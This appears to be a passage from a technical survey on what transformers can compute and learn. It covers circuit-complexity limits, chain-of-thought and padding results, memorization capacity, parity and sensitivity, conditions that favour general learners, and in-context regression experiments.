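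Two larger classes serve as landmarks. L contains the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to $\log n$, and P contains those it can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of $n$. The classes are nested:

$$\mathrm{AC}^0 \subsetneq \mathrm{TC}^0 \subseteq \mathrm{L} \subseteq \mathrm{P}.$$

Most computer scientists expect the last two inclusions to be strict as well, but Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that nobody has even proved that TC0 and P are different.

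### The limit for a fixed number of layers

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers computes only functions in uniform TC0 if, on an input of $n$ tokens, each number inside it has at most $c \log n$ bits for some constant $c$. This is enough precision for one position in the text to store the address of another, but not enough for it to store the whole text.

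Their proof replaces the transformer with a circuit, piece by piece. Most operations in a transformer, such as comparing a query with a key, take only a few numbers as input. For a prompt of $n$ tokens, those numbers total some multiple of $\log n$ bits. A circuit can compute such an operation with a lookup table that has one AND gate for every possible input and OR gates to assemble the answers. The table is only three levels deep, and its size is a power of $n$ because $c \log n$ bits have $n^c$ possible values. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, for example, $\log_2 n$ is 10, and 10 bits have 1,024 possible values.

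The exception is the sum that attention takes over all $n$ positions, which has far too many possible inputs for a table. Threshold gates, which generalize majority gates, can compute that sum in some constant number of levels, $d_\oplus$. Each transformer layer then takes $9 + 2d_\oplus$ levels, and a transformer with $d$ layers becomes a circuit of depth

$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d.$$

This expression doesn't contain $n$, so a longer prompt makes the circuit larger but no deeper.

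Several familiar kinds of reasoning probably lie outside TC0. One is tracking the order of five objects through an arbitrarily long series of shuffles. This is an example of simulating a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. Other kinds of reasoning probably outside TC0 are deciding whether a network of one-way streets has a route between two points, working out everything that follows from a list of if-then rules, and deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula.

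The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but each of these exclusions does. It rules out the shuffling problem if TC0 differs from NC1, a class that contains it, the if-then rules if TC0 differs from P, and the logical formulas if TC0 differs from NP. The assumptions become safer in that order, because each class contains the one before. If someone proved that TC0 equals P, the theorem would still be true but would no longer rule out shuffles, routes or if-then rules.

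Merrill and Sabharwal also list solving linear equations, but the version that is as hard as anything in P requires the unknowns to be non-negative. Ordinary linear systems are much easier to solve in parallel, so this result does not show a serious obstacle to learning a regression from examples.

Many learning algorithms fit inside TC0. The optimal rule for coin flips only has to count and divide. Predicting a label by averaging the labels of similar examples only requires comparisons and sums, and so does any fixed number of gradient descent steps on a simple model. A learner probably doesn't fit if it needs more and more successive steps as the data grows and there is no shortcut that does them in parallel.

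The theorem also has little relevance to scaling, because it holds the model fixed and lets the prompt grow forever, whereas developers enlarge the model and use it on prompts of limited length. For any fixed length, a large enough circuit can compute any function, for example by listing every input with its answer. A bound of this kind therefore cannot show that the sophistication $S(N)$ of the best learner with $N$ weights stays below a fixed level.

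The assumption about precision is reasonable for ordinary prompts. Real models use 16 or 32 bits per number regardless of the text's length, and 11 bits are enough to number the positions in GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens. If the precision stays constant while the text grows without limit, attention eventually cannot spread evenly over all of it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta report that the transformer can then compute only functions in AC0.

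### A bound that needs no conjecture

*Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit that doesn't depend on any open question about circuits. The task is a chain of lookups. For example, a prompt might list the phone number of every office, then the office of every manager, then the manager of every employee, and finally ask for the phone number of the office of Alice's manager. The model needs these tables in the reverse order. In a decoder, the kind of transformer behind nearly all current language models, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, so the positions that hold the phone numbers can't receive information about which office matters.

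Let the transformer have $L$ layers and, in each layer, $H$ attention heads (separate attention operations running side by side) that handle $d$ numbers of $p$ bits each. Chen and colleagues proved that it cannot perform a chain of $L$ lookups on a prompt of $n$ tokens if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}.$$

One more layer makes the task easy, meaning that $Hdp$ need only grow like a power of $\log n$. The task is also easy for a single layer that writes out $L$ intermediate results. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) had used a similar argument for one layer and two functions.

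The proof treats stretches of the prompt as players who exchange messages, with one round per layer. The product $Hdp$ limits the length of the messages. Players who hold earlier text can answer questions from players who hold later text, but keep no record of the questions. Chen and colleagues show that after $L$ rounds, the last player has received identical messages for many different versions of the first table, some of which require different answers. The argument works only because decoders pass information in one direction. Proving a similar bound for encoders, in which every position can receive information from every other, would imply a breakthrough in circuit theory.

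This bound is irrelevant to any real model. For two layers and a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. Even a two-layer toy model with a single head of 64 numbers at 16 bits has $Hdp = 1{,}024$, so the theorem would apply to it only on prompts of at least about $10^{770}$ tokens. The theorem is still useful because it proves that an extra layer can do something that a moderate increase in width cannot.

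### Letting the depth grow

A model doesn't need one layer per shuffle to keep track of five objects. Two shuffles in a row are equivalent to one combined shuffle, so it can combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on. This handles 1,024 shuffles in ten rounds. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, used this idea to show that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton on $n$ symbols with

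$$4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$$

layers. This comes to 29 layers for 64 symbols and 77 layers for 262,144. The same problem that defeats every fixed-depth transformer on long enough inputs (assuming TC0 differs from NC1) may therefore give a deep model no trouble at any length it will meet. Width is much less useful here. A fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC0 even if its width grows as a power of $n$.

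Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds solutions like this. They trained transformers on 100 million sequences of shuffles of five objects, up to 1,024 shuffles long, and supplied the correct arrangement after every shuffle. For each network size, they recorded the greatest length at which the best training run was still at least 95% accurate. That length doubled with about every 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the formula. When they kept the depth at six layers, doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. The theory predicted the training results well here, but these networks had nothing else to learn and received every intermediate answer as a label.

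The paper gives a similar construction for finding routes through a network. Once the model has computed which points are within four steps of each other, it can compute whether two points are within eight by checking whether some point is within four steps of both. For a network of $n$ points this takes $18 + 2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ layers, so 80 layers would be enough for 2.1 billion points, a limit that Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But the construction adds $n^3$ blank tokens to the prompt, which is about 2 million for 128 points and about $10^{28}$ for 2.1 billion.

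### Blank tokens and written steps

Blank tokens like these, called padding, carry no information but give each layer more positions to compute in. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, a second paper from the same year (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), proved that fixed-depth transformers with a polynomial amount of padding can solve every problem in TC0 and no others. Theorists already knew that such transformers could solve only problems in TC0, but not whether they could solve all of them.

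The proof uses a known equivalence between TC0 and a kind of logic. Any problem in TC0 can be written as a formula with some number $k$ of variables that stand for positions in the input. The transformer uses $n^k$ padding tokens, one for each way of choosing the $k$ positions, and evaluates the formula for all the choices at once. It uses one layer for each level of nesting in the formula.

Padding can't make a computation deeper, but a model can combine it with looping, which runs the same block of layers repeatedly. Merrill and Sabharwal's *Exact Expressive Power* shows that a padded transformer with about $(\log n)^d$ repetitions solves exactly the problems in $\mathrm{TC}^d$, the class of threshold circuits whose depth grows like $(\log n)^d$. Across all values of $d$, these classes make up NC, the problems that a parallel computer can solve quickly. The paper assumes an idealized form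 of attention, but *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) finds that such results hold under many modelling choices and that depth and numerical precision matter most.

A transformer can compute more when it writes a chain of thought, because each token it writes can depend on all the earlier ones. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) showed that a transformer that writes $t$ tokens can carry out $t$ steps of any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

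The transformer reconstructs the Turing machine's tape from its own text. Each token it writes records the machine's new state, the symbol the machine wrote and the direction the machine moved. The transformer adds up these moves to work out where the machine is on the tape. To read the symbol there, it finds the last time the machine was at that location and copies the symbol the machine wrote. Attention can do both the adding and the searching. The construction needs numbers of about $\log(n + t)$ bits, idealized attention and a slightly modified normalization step.

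How much power this adds depends on how many tokens the model writes. With only about $\log n$ tokens, it stays inside TC0, because there are so few possible chains of that length that a circuit can check them all in parallel. With about $n$ tokens, it can simulate any finite automaton, and with a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P. It can then run any learning algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the amount of data, although Merrill and Sabharwal warn that so many forward passes through a large model are likely to be impractical.

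The table below collects these results. In each case, the transformer can attend to its whole input, so its memory consists of the prompt, any padding, and any tokens it has written.

| Added computation | Bits per number | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | Constant | At most AC0 |
| None | About $\log n$ | At most TC0 |
| Polynomial padding | About $\log n$ | Exactly TC0 |
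| Polynomial padding, layers repeated about $(\log n)^d$ times | About $\log n$ | Exactly $\mathrm{TC}^d$ |
| About $\log n$ written tokens | About $\log n$ | At most TC0 |
| About $n$ written tokens | About $\log n$ | All finite automata, and nothing that needs much more than $n^2$ time |
| Polynomially many written tokens | About $\log n$ | Exactly P |

Extra depth can achieve more per step than written reasoning. Repeating a block of layers about $\log n$ times is enough to simulate an automaton, while writing $\log n$ tokens probably is not. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that a looped transformer can perform any deterministic computation that a chain of thought can, in the same number of iterations. So if developers built models that loop, a ban on written reasoning would not by itself limit the models' serial depth.

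### Universal computation

A transformer with no limit on how much it writes can simulate any Turing machine, so it can compute anything that any computer can. Early proofs of this assumed unlimited numerical precision or idealized attention. Kolaitis and Sengupta report a 2026 proof by Jiang and colleagues that instead uses softmax attention, the kind in real models, and precision that grows only logarithmically.

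Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, demonstrated universality in Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model Google had already released. They translated a small universal Turing machine into 2,027 rules, each of which replaces a specific pair of symbols with one or two others. They then found a single prompt with which the model applied every rule correctly when its output was always the most probable next token.

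To run a program, one encodes it in a long string of symbols. The model receives the first two symbols, its output is added to the end of the string, and the two-symbol window moves along by one. When language models generate text, by contrast, each new token normally comes right after the text the model has just received. The string can also grow without limit, so the machine's memory lies outside the model's context.

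For this kind of universality, the model only has to answer 2,027 fixed questions correctly. It doesn't need to plan, remember or generalize, so a lookup table with 2,027 rows would be just as universal. Someone could write an excellent learning algorithm as a program for this machine, but the algorithm would come from the programmer, so the result is not evidence about the procedure that pre-training stored in Gemini's weights.

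### Learning algorithms built by hand

A more relevant group of proofs constructs weights that make a transformer learn from the examples in its prompt. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023), by Bai and colleagues, shows how $2L$ transformer layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on a separate two-layer neural network. The smaller network's weights exist only as numbers passing through the transformer, which adjusts them to fit the examples and then uses them to answer. At this rate, GPT-3's 96 layers would have room for 48 steps if they did nothing else. That is real learning, but training even a small network usually takes many more steps.

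The same transformer can also choose between learning algorithms. In one of the paper's constructions, the transformer applies several methods to some of the examples, measures how well each predicts the rest, and answers with the best one. One network with fixed weights can therefore suit several kinds of data. Bai and colleagues also report experiments in which trained transformers selected among algorithms.

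*Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* (2023), by Giannou and colleagues, treats the input as a computer's memory, with separate areas for instructions, data and scratch work. Each pass through a 13-layer block executes one instruction, and feeding the output back in executes the next. The instruction set can consist of a single operation, which subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different instruction if the result isn't positive. The paper's programs include learning algorithms that use backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients in a neural network. The number of learning steps depends on how many times the block runs, so it isn't limited by the block's 13 layers.

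But attention isn't essential for this. *Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves a similar result for a looped 23-layer network with no attention. Since such different designs can all run any program, this ability is a poor guide to which of them will become good learners through training on text.

### Functions supplied by the prompt

Petrov and colleagues proved that the right prompt can make a fixed transformer approximate any continuous function, but their construction requires unrealistically long prompts. According to *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025), these prompts are also made of freely chosen vectors rather than words, and although one attention head is enough, the number of layers has to grow in proportion to the length of the sequence.

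*Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (Hsu and Lai, 2026) casts further doubt on how much such results reveal about trained models. It proves that a single attention layer with random weights can approximate any function in a broad class of reasonably smooth functions, if someone chooses the right prompt vectors. With these vectors, attention reproduces kernel regression, a statistical method that predicts the value at a point by averaging stored values, giving more weight to those from nearby points.

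In this construction, the network has learned nothing, and all the information about the function is in the prompt. The number of stored values also rises quickly with the number of variables. A simple version of kernel regression stores values on a grid, which has 10 billion points for ten variables with ten values each. Hsu and Lai find a trade-off between the length of the prompt, the size of the numbers in it and the width of the network. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that much shorter prompts can suffice when a specially designed activation function replaces the original one in the first layer.

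These proofs do not show that gradient descent would find the hand-built weights, and any good learner it does find may work quite differently. The constructions can still refute claims that a transformer's design rules out a certain kind of learning, because one working example is enough to do so.

### How many contexts the weights can store

A model could also do well on its training data by memorizing it. Madden, Fox and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Next-token prediction capacity*, worked out how far this can go. For a model with $k$ weights and a vocabulary of $\omega$ tokens, they asked for how many different contexts it could match any next-token probabilities one might choose. Each context requires $\omega - 1$ independent probabilities, so the model can fit at most

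$$\frac{k}{\omega - 1}$$

contexts in general. If the probabilities come from counts in a finite collection of documents, the upper bound is about twice as high. Madden and colleagues also proved that a transformer with a single layer can reach this capacity up to a constant factor.

For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the two limits are roughly 3.5 million and 7 million contexts. It was trained on about 300 billion tokens, nearly all preceded by different contexts. If the right predictions had been unrelated, the model could have fitted only a tiny fraction of them. It can do much better on real text because one rule may cover any number of contexts.

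The capacity grows in direct proportion to the number of weights, so it doesn't limit what larger models can store. In a numerical experiment, Madden and colleagues found that gradient-based training could reach the lowest possible loss with about the minimum number of weights the theory requires. Memorization on this scale also doesn't depend on attention. They proved that a network that replaces attention with a weighted average of the tokens has essentially the same capacity, even though the average cannot match queries with keys.

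## Theory of which algorithms training finds

Many settings of a network's weights can predict the same text about equally well. Some implement many special rules, and others implement a general procedure for learning from context. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues proposed several conditions that affect which kind training produces. Their paper is about mesa-optimizers, but most of their reasoning applies to any general learner.

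### Conditions that favour a general learner

Gradient descent can find an algorithm only if a path of fairly steady improvement leads to it, a condition Hubinger and colleagues call reachability. An algorithm whose parts are useless until they all work together may not be reachable. A larger network has more weights to adjust, which may create more of these paths, but nobody has proved that size makes every useful algorithm reachable.

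A larger network can also represent more algorithms, but its size reduces the pressure to learn general ones. A small network has to compress what it learns, and a general procedure is a compressed version of many special rules. A larger network has room to store more of those rules separately.

Training tends to favour algorithms with short descriptions, even when the network has room for longer ones. Developers often penalize large weights, and even without a penalty, networks tend to fit simple functions to their data. To get through a long maze, for example, a network could store every turn or a general method for solving mazes, and the general method may well have the shorter description. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a strong enough preference for short descriptions could produce a general maze solver from training on a single maze. As developers scale up the training data, its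 growing variety should strengthen this effect, because each new kind of task adds to the task-specific rules a network would have to store without lengthening the general method.

A preference for fast computation disfavors the general method, which computes its answer each time instead of looking it up. A transformer's limited number of layers creates such a preference, and extra layers or a chain of thought weaken it.

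Hubinger and colleagues use a toy model to show how variety favours a general method. Suppose training has a budget of $P$ bits of optimization, where each bit halves the set of remaining options, and must prepare the network for $N$ situations that each call for a different response. Building a network that can do $x$ bits of optimization by itself, whenever it runs, uses up $f(x)$ of the budget. The rest goes into stored rules, and the $N$ situations share it equally. The best choice is

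$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x .$$

If $f(x) = x^2$ and the budget is a million bits, the best network for 10 situations gets nearly 100,000 bits per situation from stored rules and only 5 from its own optimization. With 10,000 situations, the whole budget goes into the network's own optimization, which provides 1,000 bits in every situation. Adding more situations would not change this, but quadrupling the budget would double the 1,000 bits. Sophistication has no ceiling in this example, although Hubinger and colleagues note that a real network's computing power would impose one.

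### Algorithms that work at any size

The preference for fast computation is the easiest of these conditions to make precise. A network that sorts lists of 50 numbers may have learned to sort, or it may have learned something that only works on short lists. Davidovich and Ringel (2026), in *Algorithmic Task Capture, Computational Complexity, and Inductive Bias of Infinite Transformers*, define a test that separates the two. Let $T$ be the size of a problem, such as the length of the list. The network first trains on $P_0$ problems of size up to $T_0$, and then on

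$$C_0 \log(T/T_0)$$

more problems of size up to $T$. It has captured the task if, for every sufficiently small error rate $\delta$, there are fixed values of $P_0$, $T_0$ and $C_0$ that keep its errors below $\delta$ at every larger size. Each doubling in size then costs the same number of new examples. If going from 50 items to 100 takes 1,000 examples, going from 50 to 51,200 takes 10,000.

Ideally, a network with the right method would need no new examples. Davidovich and Ringel allow a few because attention spreads more thinly over longer inputs, so even a correct method may need some recalibration. They don't let the number of examples grow like a power of $T$, because the network could then be relearning the task at each size.

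They measure a task's difficulty by how fast a method can solve it most of the time. An efficient polynomial-time heuristic scheme, or EPTHS, of complexity $O(T^k)$ has a version for every error rate $\delta$ that solves more than a fraction $1-\delta$ of random problems in time proportional to

$$\eta(1/\delta)\,T^k .$$

The function $\eta$ can grow arbitrarily fast, so reducing the error rate may take a very large amount of resources. The limit of $T^k$ applies only to the resources needed for larger problems.

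Davidovich and Ringel prove that an infinitely wide transformer that has captured a task is itself an EPTHS for that task, with complexity $O(T^{3+\varepsilon})$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$. It therefore cannot capture a task for which every such scheme is slower. The proof uses the fact that, as a network becomes infinitely wide, its prediction for a new problem $X$ approaches a weighted sum of comparisons with the $P$ training problems:

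$$f(X) = \sum_{\nu=1}^{P} \alpha_\nu K(X, X^{(\nu)}).$$

Here $K$ measures how similarly the network treats two problems, and training determines the coefficients $\alpha_\nu$. For a transformer, $K$ depends on correlations between tokens across the whole input, and estimating it with $M$ random samples for each of the $P$ problems takes time proportional to $PMT^3$. The error is proportional to $\sqrt{P/M}$, so $M$ must grow in proportion to $P$ to keep the error fixed. Capture allows $P$ to grow only like $\log T$, so the total time grows like $(\log T)^2\,T^3$, which is below $T^{3+\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$ when $T$ is large enough.

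The bound falls to $O(T^{2+\varepsilon})$ under a further assumption, that a trained transformer of finite width $N$ differs from an infinitely wide one by about $P^\gamma/N$ for some constant $\gamma$. A width that grows like a power of $\log T$ is then enough to imitate the infinitely wide one, and one forward pass takes time proportional to $T^2$, apart from logarithmic factors. Davidovich and Ringel extend this bound to "rich" training, in which the network develops new internal features, as well as "lazy" training, in which the comparison $K$ stays fixed. They prove a version of the assumption for one idealized training method, but how well it holds on problems far larger than those in training is an open question.

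An infinitely wide transformer can approximate any function, given suitable weights. Some tasks are still beyond it because capture requires training to select those weights using very few examples of large problems. The function that training selects from so few examples always takes little compute to evaluate. More data would loosen the limit. If the number of new examples could grow like $T^\kappa$, the first bound would become $O(T^{3+2\kappa})$.

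For a transformer of fixed size, a limit of $T^2$ operations on a prompt of $T$ examples is unsurprising, because its forward pass takes no more. The new result is that extra width doesn't raise the limit. Many ways of learning from the examples fit within it, including fitting a straight line or comparing every example with every other. Exact Gaussian process regression, a flexible statistical method, takes about $T^3$ operations in its standard form, so a transformer could capture it only if some method within the limit gave nearly the same answers.

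Davidovich and Ringel also trained small transformers on six tasks. In the induction task, the transformer has to find the earlier occurrence of the last token and copy the token that followed it. In the minimum cut task, it has to find the least capacity that must be removed from a network of links to separate two points. In context-free parsing, it has to decide whether a string obeys a grammar with nested phrases.

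| Task | Time that known methods take | Did the transformer capture it? |
|---|---|---|
| Induction | About $T$ | Yes |
| Sorting | About $T \log T$ | Yes |
| Finding a three-letter pattern | About $T$ | On average, but individual runs varied |
| Shortest path | About $T \log T$ | No |
| Minimum cut | About $T^2 \log T$ | No |
| Context-free parsing | More than $T^2$ | No |

The induction network had only two layers and kept working from length 50 to length 10,000. On shortest path and minimum cut, the number of new examples grew faster and faster with problem size, even in networks of 40 layers.

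The bound can explain only the failure on context-free parsing, and only if there is no faster way to parse the strings that Davidovich and Ringel used, which nobody has proved. The bound permits both shortest path and minimum cut but doesn't guarantee success on them, so something else stopped the networks. Davidovich and Ringel conjecture that the true bias is towards much simpler functions than their bound requires. The training method may also have contributed. They increased the problem size gradually, typically by 20% at a time, for the three tasks that the networks captured and for parsing, but not for shortest path or minimum cut.

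By design, these bounds cover only transformers with a fixed number of layers making a single prediction. They don't limit a family of models that grows deeper, or a model that writes out its reasoning in a scratchpad (space for intermediate results).

### Functions that transformers can compute but rarely learn

Parity is a much simpler task than shortest path. The network only has to decide whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s. The problem is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak constructed transformer weights that solve it for strings of any length. Yet researchers have consistently found parity hard to train transformers on, and transformers that learn it for short strings fail on longer ones. Older recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and update a running summary, learn it easily.

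Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace the difficulty to sensitivity. For a yes-or-no function, sensitivity is the number of input bits that would each change the answer if flipped alone, averaged over all inputs. For strings of $n$ bits, parity has a sensitivity of $n$, because every flip changes the answer. A majority vote has a sensitivity of about $\sqrt{n}$, and a function that repeats the first bit has a sensitivity of 1.

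Attention averages over positions, so one bit among thousands barely changes the result. To compute parity, a transformer has to amplify that tiny difference until it reverses the answer, and a slight change to the weights upsets the amplification. Hahn and Rofin consider a random change of small size to the weights of a network with $L$ layers, width $d$ and outputs of $1$ or $-1$. They prove that on long enough inputs, the average squared change in its output is at least about

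$$\frac{\text{sensitivity}}{n} - L e^{-\Omega(d)},$$

where $\Omega(d)$ stands for something that grows at least in proportion to $d$. For parity, the first term is 1 however small the change to the weights. A network that always output zero would differ from the right answer by the same amount. So the weights that compute parity for long strings sit in a very narrow hole in the loss, with no gentle slope around it.

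Hahn and Rofin's experiments are consistent with the theory. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how steeply the loss rose around each solution. For parity, the steepness increased with length, while for less sensitive functions it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly changed. They also trained networks on 128 to 512 of the 1,024 possible inputs to random 10-bit functions, and the networks learned functions less sensitive than the true ones. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) cites work by Vasudeva and colleagues that also links low sensitivity to flatter solutions for inputs other than bits.

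The theorem applies to very long inputs and to encoders, whereas language models are decoders. It describes the shape of the loss, not the path training takes through it. Still, it gives a reason to expect some kinds of learning algorithm and not others. Many statistical methods have low sensitivity, since no single example out of a thousand should change the answer much. Working out an exact rule can require high sensitivity, because one counterexample can eliminate a hypothesis that every other example supports.

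### Intermediate steps

A chain of thought makes parity easy. If the network writes the running parity after each bit, each new parity depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the same is true of any finite automaton, and that the sensitivity of each written step stays bounded however long the input is. In their experiments with written steps, the loss remained fairly flat around the solution even for strings of about 300 bits.

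Intermediate steps can also help training find a rule that it would otherwise have to find all at once. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study a version of parity in which only some of the bits count and the network must learn which ones. If 32 out of 64 bits count, there are about $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possible sets. A guess that gets 31 of the 32 right predicts no better than chance, so gradients carry almost no information about which bits count. Kim and Suzuki prove that when the bits that count are a fixed fraction of the total, no polynomial number of gradient steps is enough to learn the rule without intermediate steps, even with an exponentially large set of examples. The proof assumes that each gradient contains a tiny worst-case error.

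A one-layer transformer can learn to compute the parity of a hidden set of bits in a single gradient update if it is also trained on the parities of pairs of those bits, pairs of pairs, and so on. The first of these extra targets each depend on just two bits, and 64 bits form only 2,016 pairs. The transformer can also learn efficiently by generating the intermediate answers itself, as long as it has extra data to check them against.

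The negative result applies only to methods that average the gradient over all the examples. Kim and Suzuki point out that Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, finds the hidden bits from a number of examples proportional to the length of the string. In principle, a network trained on a few examples at a time can also find them in polynomial time, but nobody expects ordinary training to produce a network that does.

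*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about how well a network does on new data. For an idealized learner that finds flat solutions with small weights, the paper's bound on the error for parity grows linearly with length if the network writes intermediate steps and exponentially if it doesn't. These are upper bounds, so an exponential one doesn't prove that learning without steps is exponentially hard. Part of the calculation also relies on measured values. For one simple function of 20 bits, the bound that uses them is informative from 8,192 examples, while the fully proved bound needs about 2 billion.

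These results bear on Christiano's question of how much of a model's ability comes from copying written reasoning. A textbook with worked solutions provides intermediate steps as training targets, much like Kim and Suzuki's, while a list of answers doesn't. Gradient descent may therefore find a procedure far more easily when people have written out its steps than it would find a similarly difficult procedure that nobody has written out.

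### Combining what the network already knows

Training on the parts of a task doesn't always make the whole task easier to learn. In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms*, Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues (2024) trained LLaMA-style networks with 150 million weights on four tasks and the operations that make them up. In one task, the last two letters of each word match the first two letters of another, and the network has to follow this chain and output the word to the right of each match. The training also included copying, copying in reverse and following the chain as separate tasks.

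The network learned all the parts perfectly, but it needed about a million examples to learn the combination, roughly ten times as many as all the parts required together. Training on the parts made hardly any difference. A simple search procedure that started with the basic operations could find the right combination from a single example.

Thomm and colleagues also prove that, on some series of datasets indexed by $n$, gradient descent needs $n^k$ times as much data as the best possible learner, for any $k$. The proof uses datasets with a hard puzzle hidden in the training data and its solution hidden in the test answers. A network that memorizes the data quickly and then stops improving hasn't done enough computation to solve the puzzle. The proof relies on standard assumptions about which problems are hard, and it shows that such datasets exist, not that ordinary text resembles them.

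Intermediate targets helped here too. A network with 28 million weights learned the chain task from 300,000 examples when extra training signals specified what its middle layers should compute. Without these signals, the larger network scored zero with the same amount of data. In separate tests with prompts, GPT-4 solved none of these problems by reasoning in text. OpenAI's o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length, solved 70% when given a description of the method.

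Lake and Baroni's network trained on many puzzles with different rules, so a general method of combining things helped it repeatedly, and it learned to combine words by rules it had just inferred. Each of Thomm and colleagues' networks had only one combination to learn, so $N$ in Hubinger and colleagues' model was too small to justify a general method. This difference explains why the results seem to contradict each other. Experiments on small transformers have since measured how varied the training tasks may need to be for a network to learn a general method.

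### Training as Bayesian inference

According to a more optimistic theory, gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference with a preference for simple programs. On this view, training will keep finding better programs as data and networks grow, because enough data outweighs any initial preference against a complicated program.

Goodfire's *From SLT to AIT*, a post from an AI interpretability company, proves a result of this kind for an idealized learner. The learner starts by giving equal credence to every setting of a network's weights within some region. As data arrive, it shifts credence towards the settings that predicted them best, and it predicts by averaging over all of them. Let $V$ be the volume of the region and $g$ any function that the network can compute. Let $V_\epsilon(g)$ be the volume of settings whose predictions stay within $\epsilon$ bits of $g$'s on every input. After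 $n$ observations,

$$\text{loss of the learner} \;\le\; \text{loss of } g + n\epsilon + \log_2 \frac{V}{V_\epsilon(g)} .$$

The proof uses the settings close to $g$, which together hold a share $V_\epsilon(g)/V$ of the initial credence. Each gives the data nearly as much probability as $g$ does, so the average probability of the data over all settings is at least $V_\epsilon(g)/V$ times a value close to its probability under $g$. Taking logarithms gives the bound.

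The last term acts as a description length. The more weights a function needs set to exact values, the smaller the volume it fills and the longer its description. As with Solomonoff induction, this length stays fixed regardless of the amount of data. The bound also holds when new inputs come from a different source than the training data.

The proof covers exact Bayesian learning, not gradient descent. A short program does not necessarily have a short description in a network's weights. The post conjectures that, for some architectures, the two lengths differ by no more than a fixed amount. Its author expects this to be false for networks in general and could not prove it for transformers that use a chain of thought. A short program may also take too many steps to fit into a transformer's layers.

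Parity shows that both gaps are real. It has a very short program, but Hahn and Rofin's theorem implies that the weights computing it for long strings fill a tiny volume, so a transformer's prior gives it very low probability. In the version with hidden bits, gradient descent can fail even with enormous amounts of data, whereas a Bayesian learner that began with equal credence in all $1.8 \times 10^{18}$ possibilities would lose at most 61 bits in total.

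More data can therefore justify a better algorithm without making it easier to find. Hidden parity is an extreme case, though, because a nearly correct solution is useless. Many learning algorithms are useful even in rough form. For example, averaging a few similar examples predicts better than ignoring them, and weighting them by similarity predicts better still. Gradient descent can improve such algorithms gradually, at least until the next improvement requires a different method.

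## Experiments with small transformers trained on known tasks

Nobody knows the best way to learn from ordinary text, so there is no standard for judging the learning procedure inside a language model. Researchers instead train small transformers on problems that statisticians already know how to solve, then compare the transformers' predictions with those of the known methods.

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022) set the pattern for this work in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*. For each prompt, they drew a new random list of 20 coefficients $w$ and some random inputs $x_i$, each a list of 20 numbers. They computed each label $y_i = w \cdot x_i$ by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. A transformer with 9.5 million weights received $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$ and so on, and had to predict each label from the pairs before it. Memorizing coefficients therefore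 didn't help, and the network had to work them out from the prompt or do something equivalent.

The standard method for this problem is least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest total squared error. Without noise, it gives exact answers after 20 examples. The trained transformer was almost as accurate on coefficients it had not seen in training. The same training method worked for other families of functions. When most of the coefficients were zero, the transformer matched Lasso, a method designed for that case. When the labels came from small neural networks, it did as well as a similar network trained by gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. On random decision trees, it beat XGBoost, a widely used program that learns trees from data. That comparison favors the transformer, though, because it had trained on a huge number of trees drawn in the same way, while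 XGBoost had only the examples in one prompt.

### One attention layer, one step of gradient descent

Matching least squares doesn't reveal how the transformer does it. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proposed a mechanism. Take the simplest case, with a single coefficient $w$ and the loss

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2 .$$

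Gradient descent moves $w$ against the slope of this loss, which is $\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)\,x_i$. One step from $w = 0$ with step size $\eta$ gives $w_1 = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$, so the prediction for a new input $x$ is

$$w_1 x = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

An attention layer can compute this sum directly. Suppose each example has key $x_i$ and passes on the information $\eta y_i$, and the new input has query $x$. The layer multiplies each $\eta y_i$ by the match between key and query, $x_i x$, and adds up the results. With lists of coefficients, only the match changes, becoming the dot product $x_i \cdot x$. The construction uses linear attention, which takes the match as the weight. Standard transformers first apply softmax, a function that turns the matches into positive weights adding up to 1.

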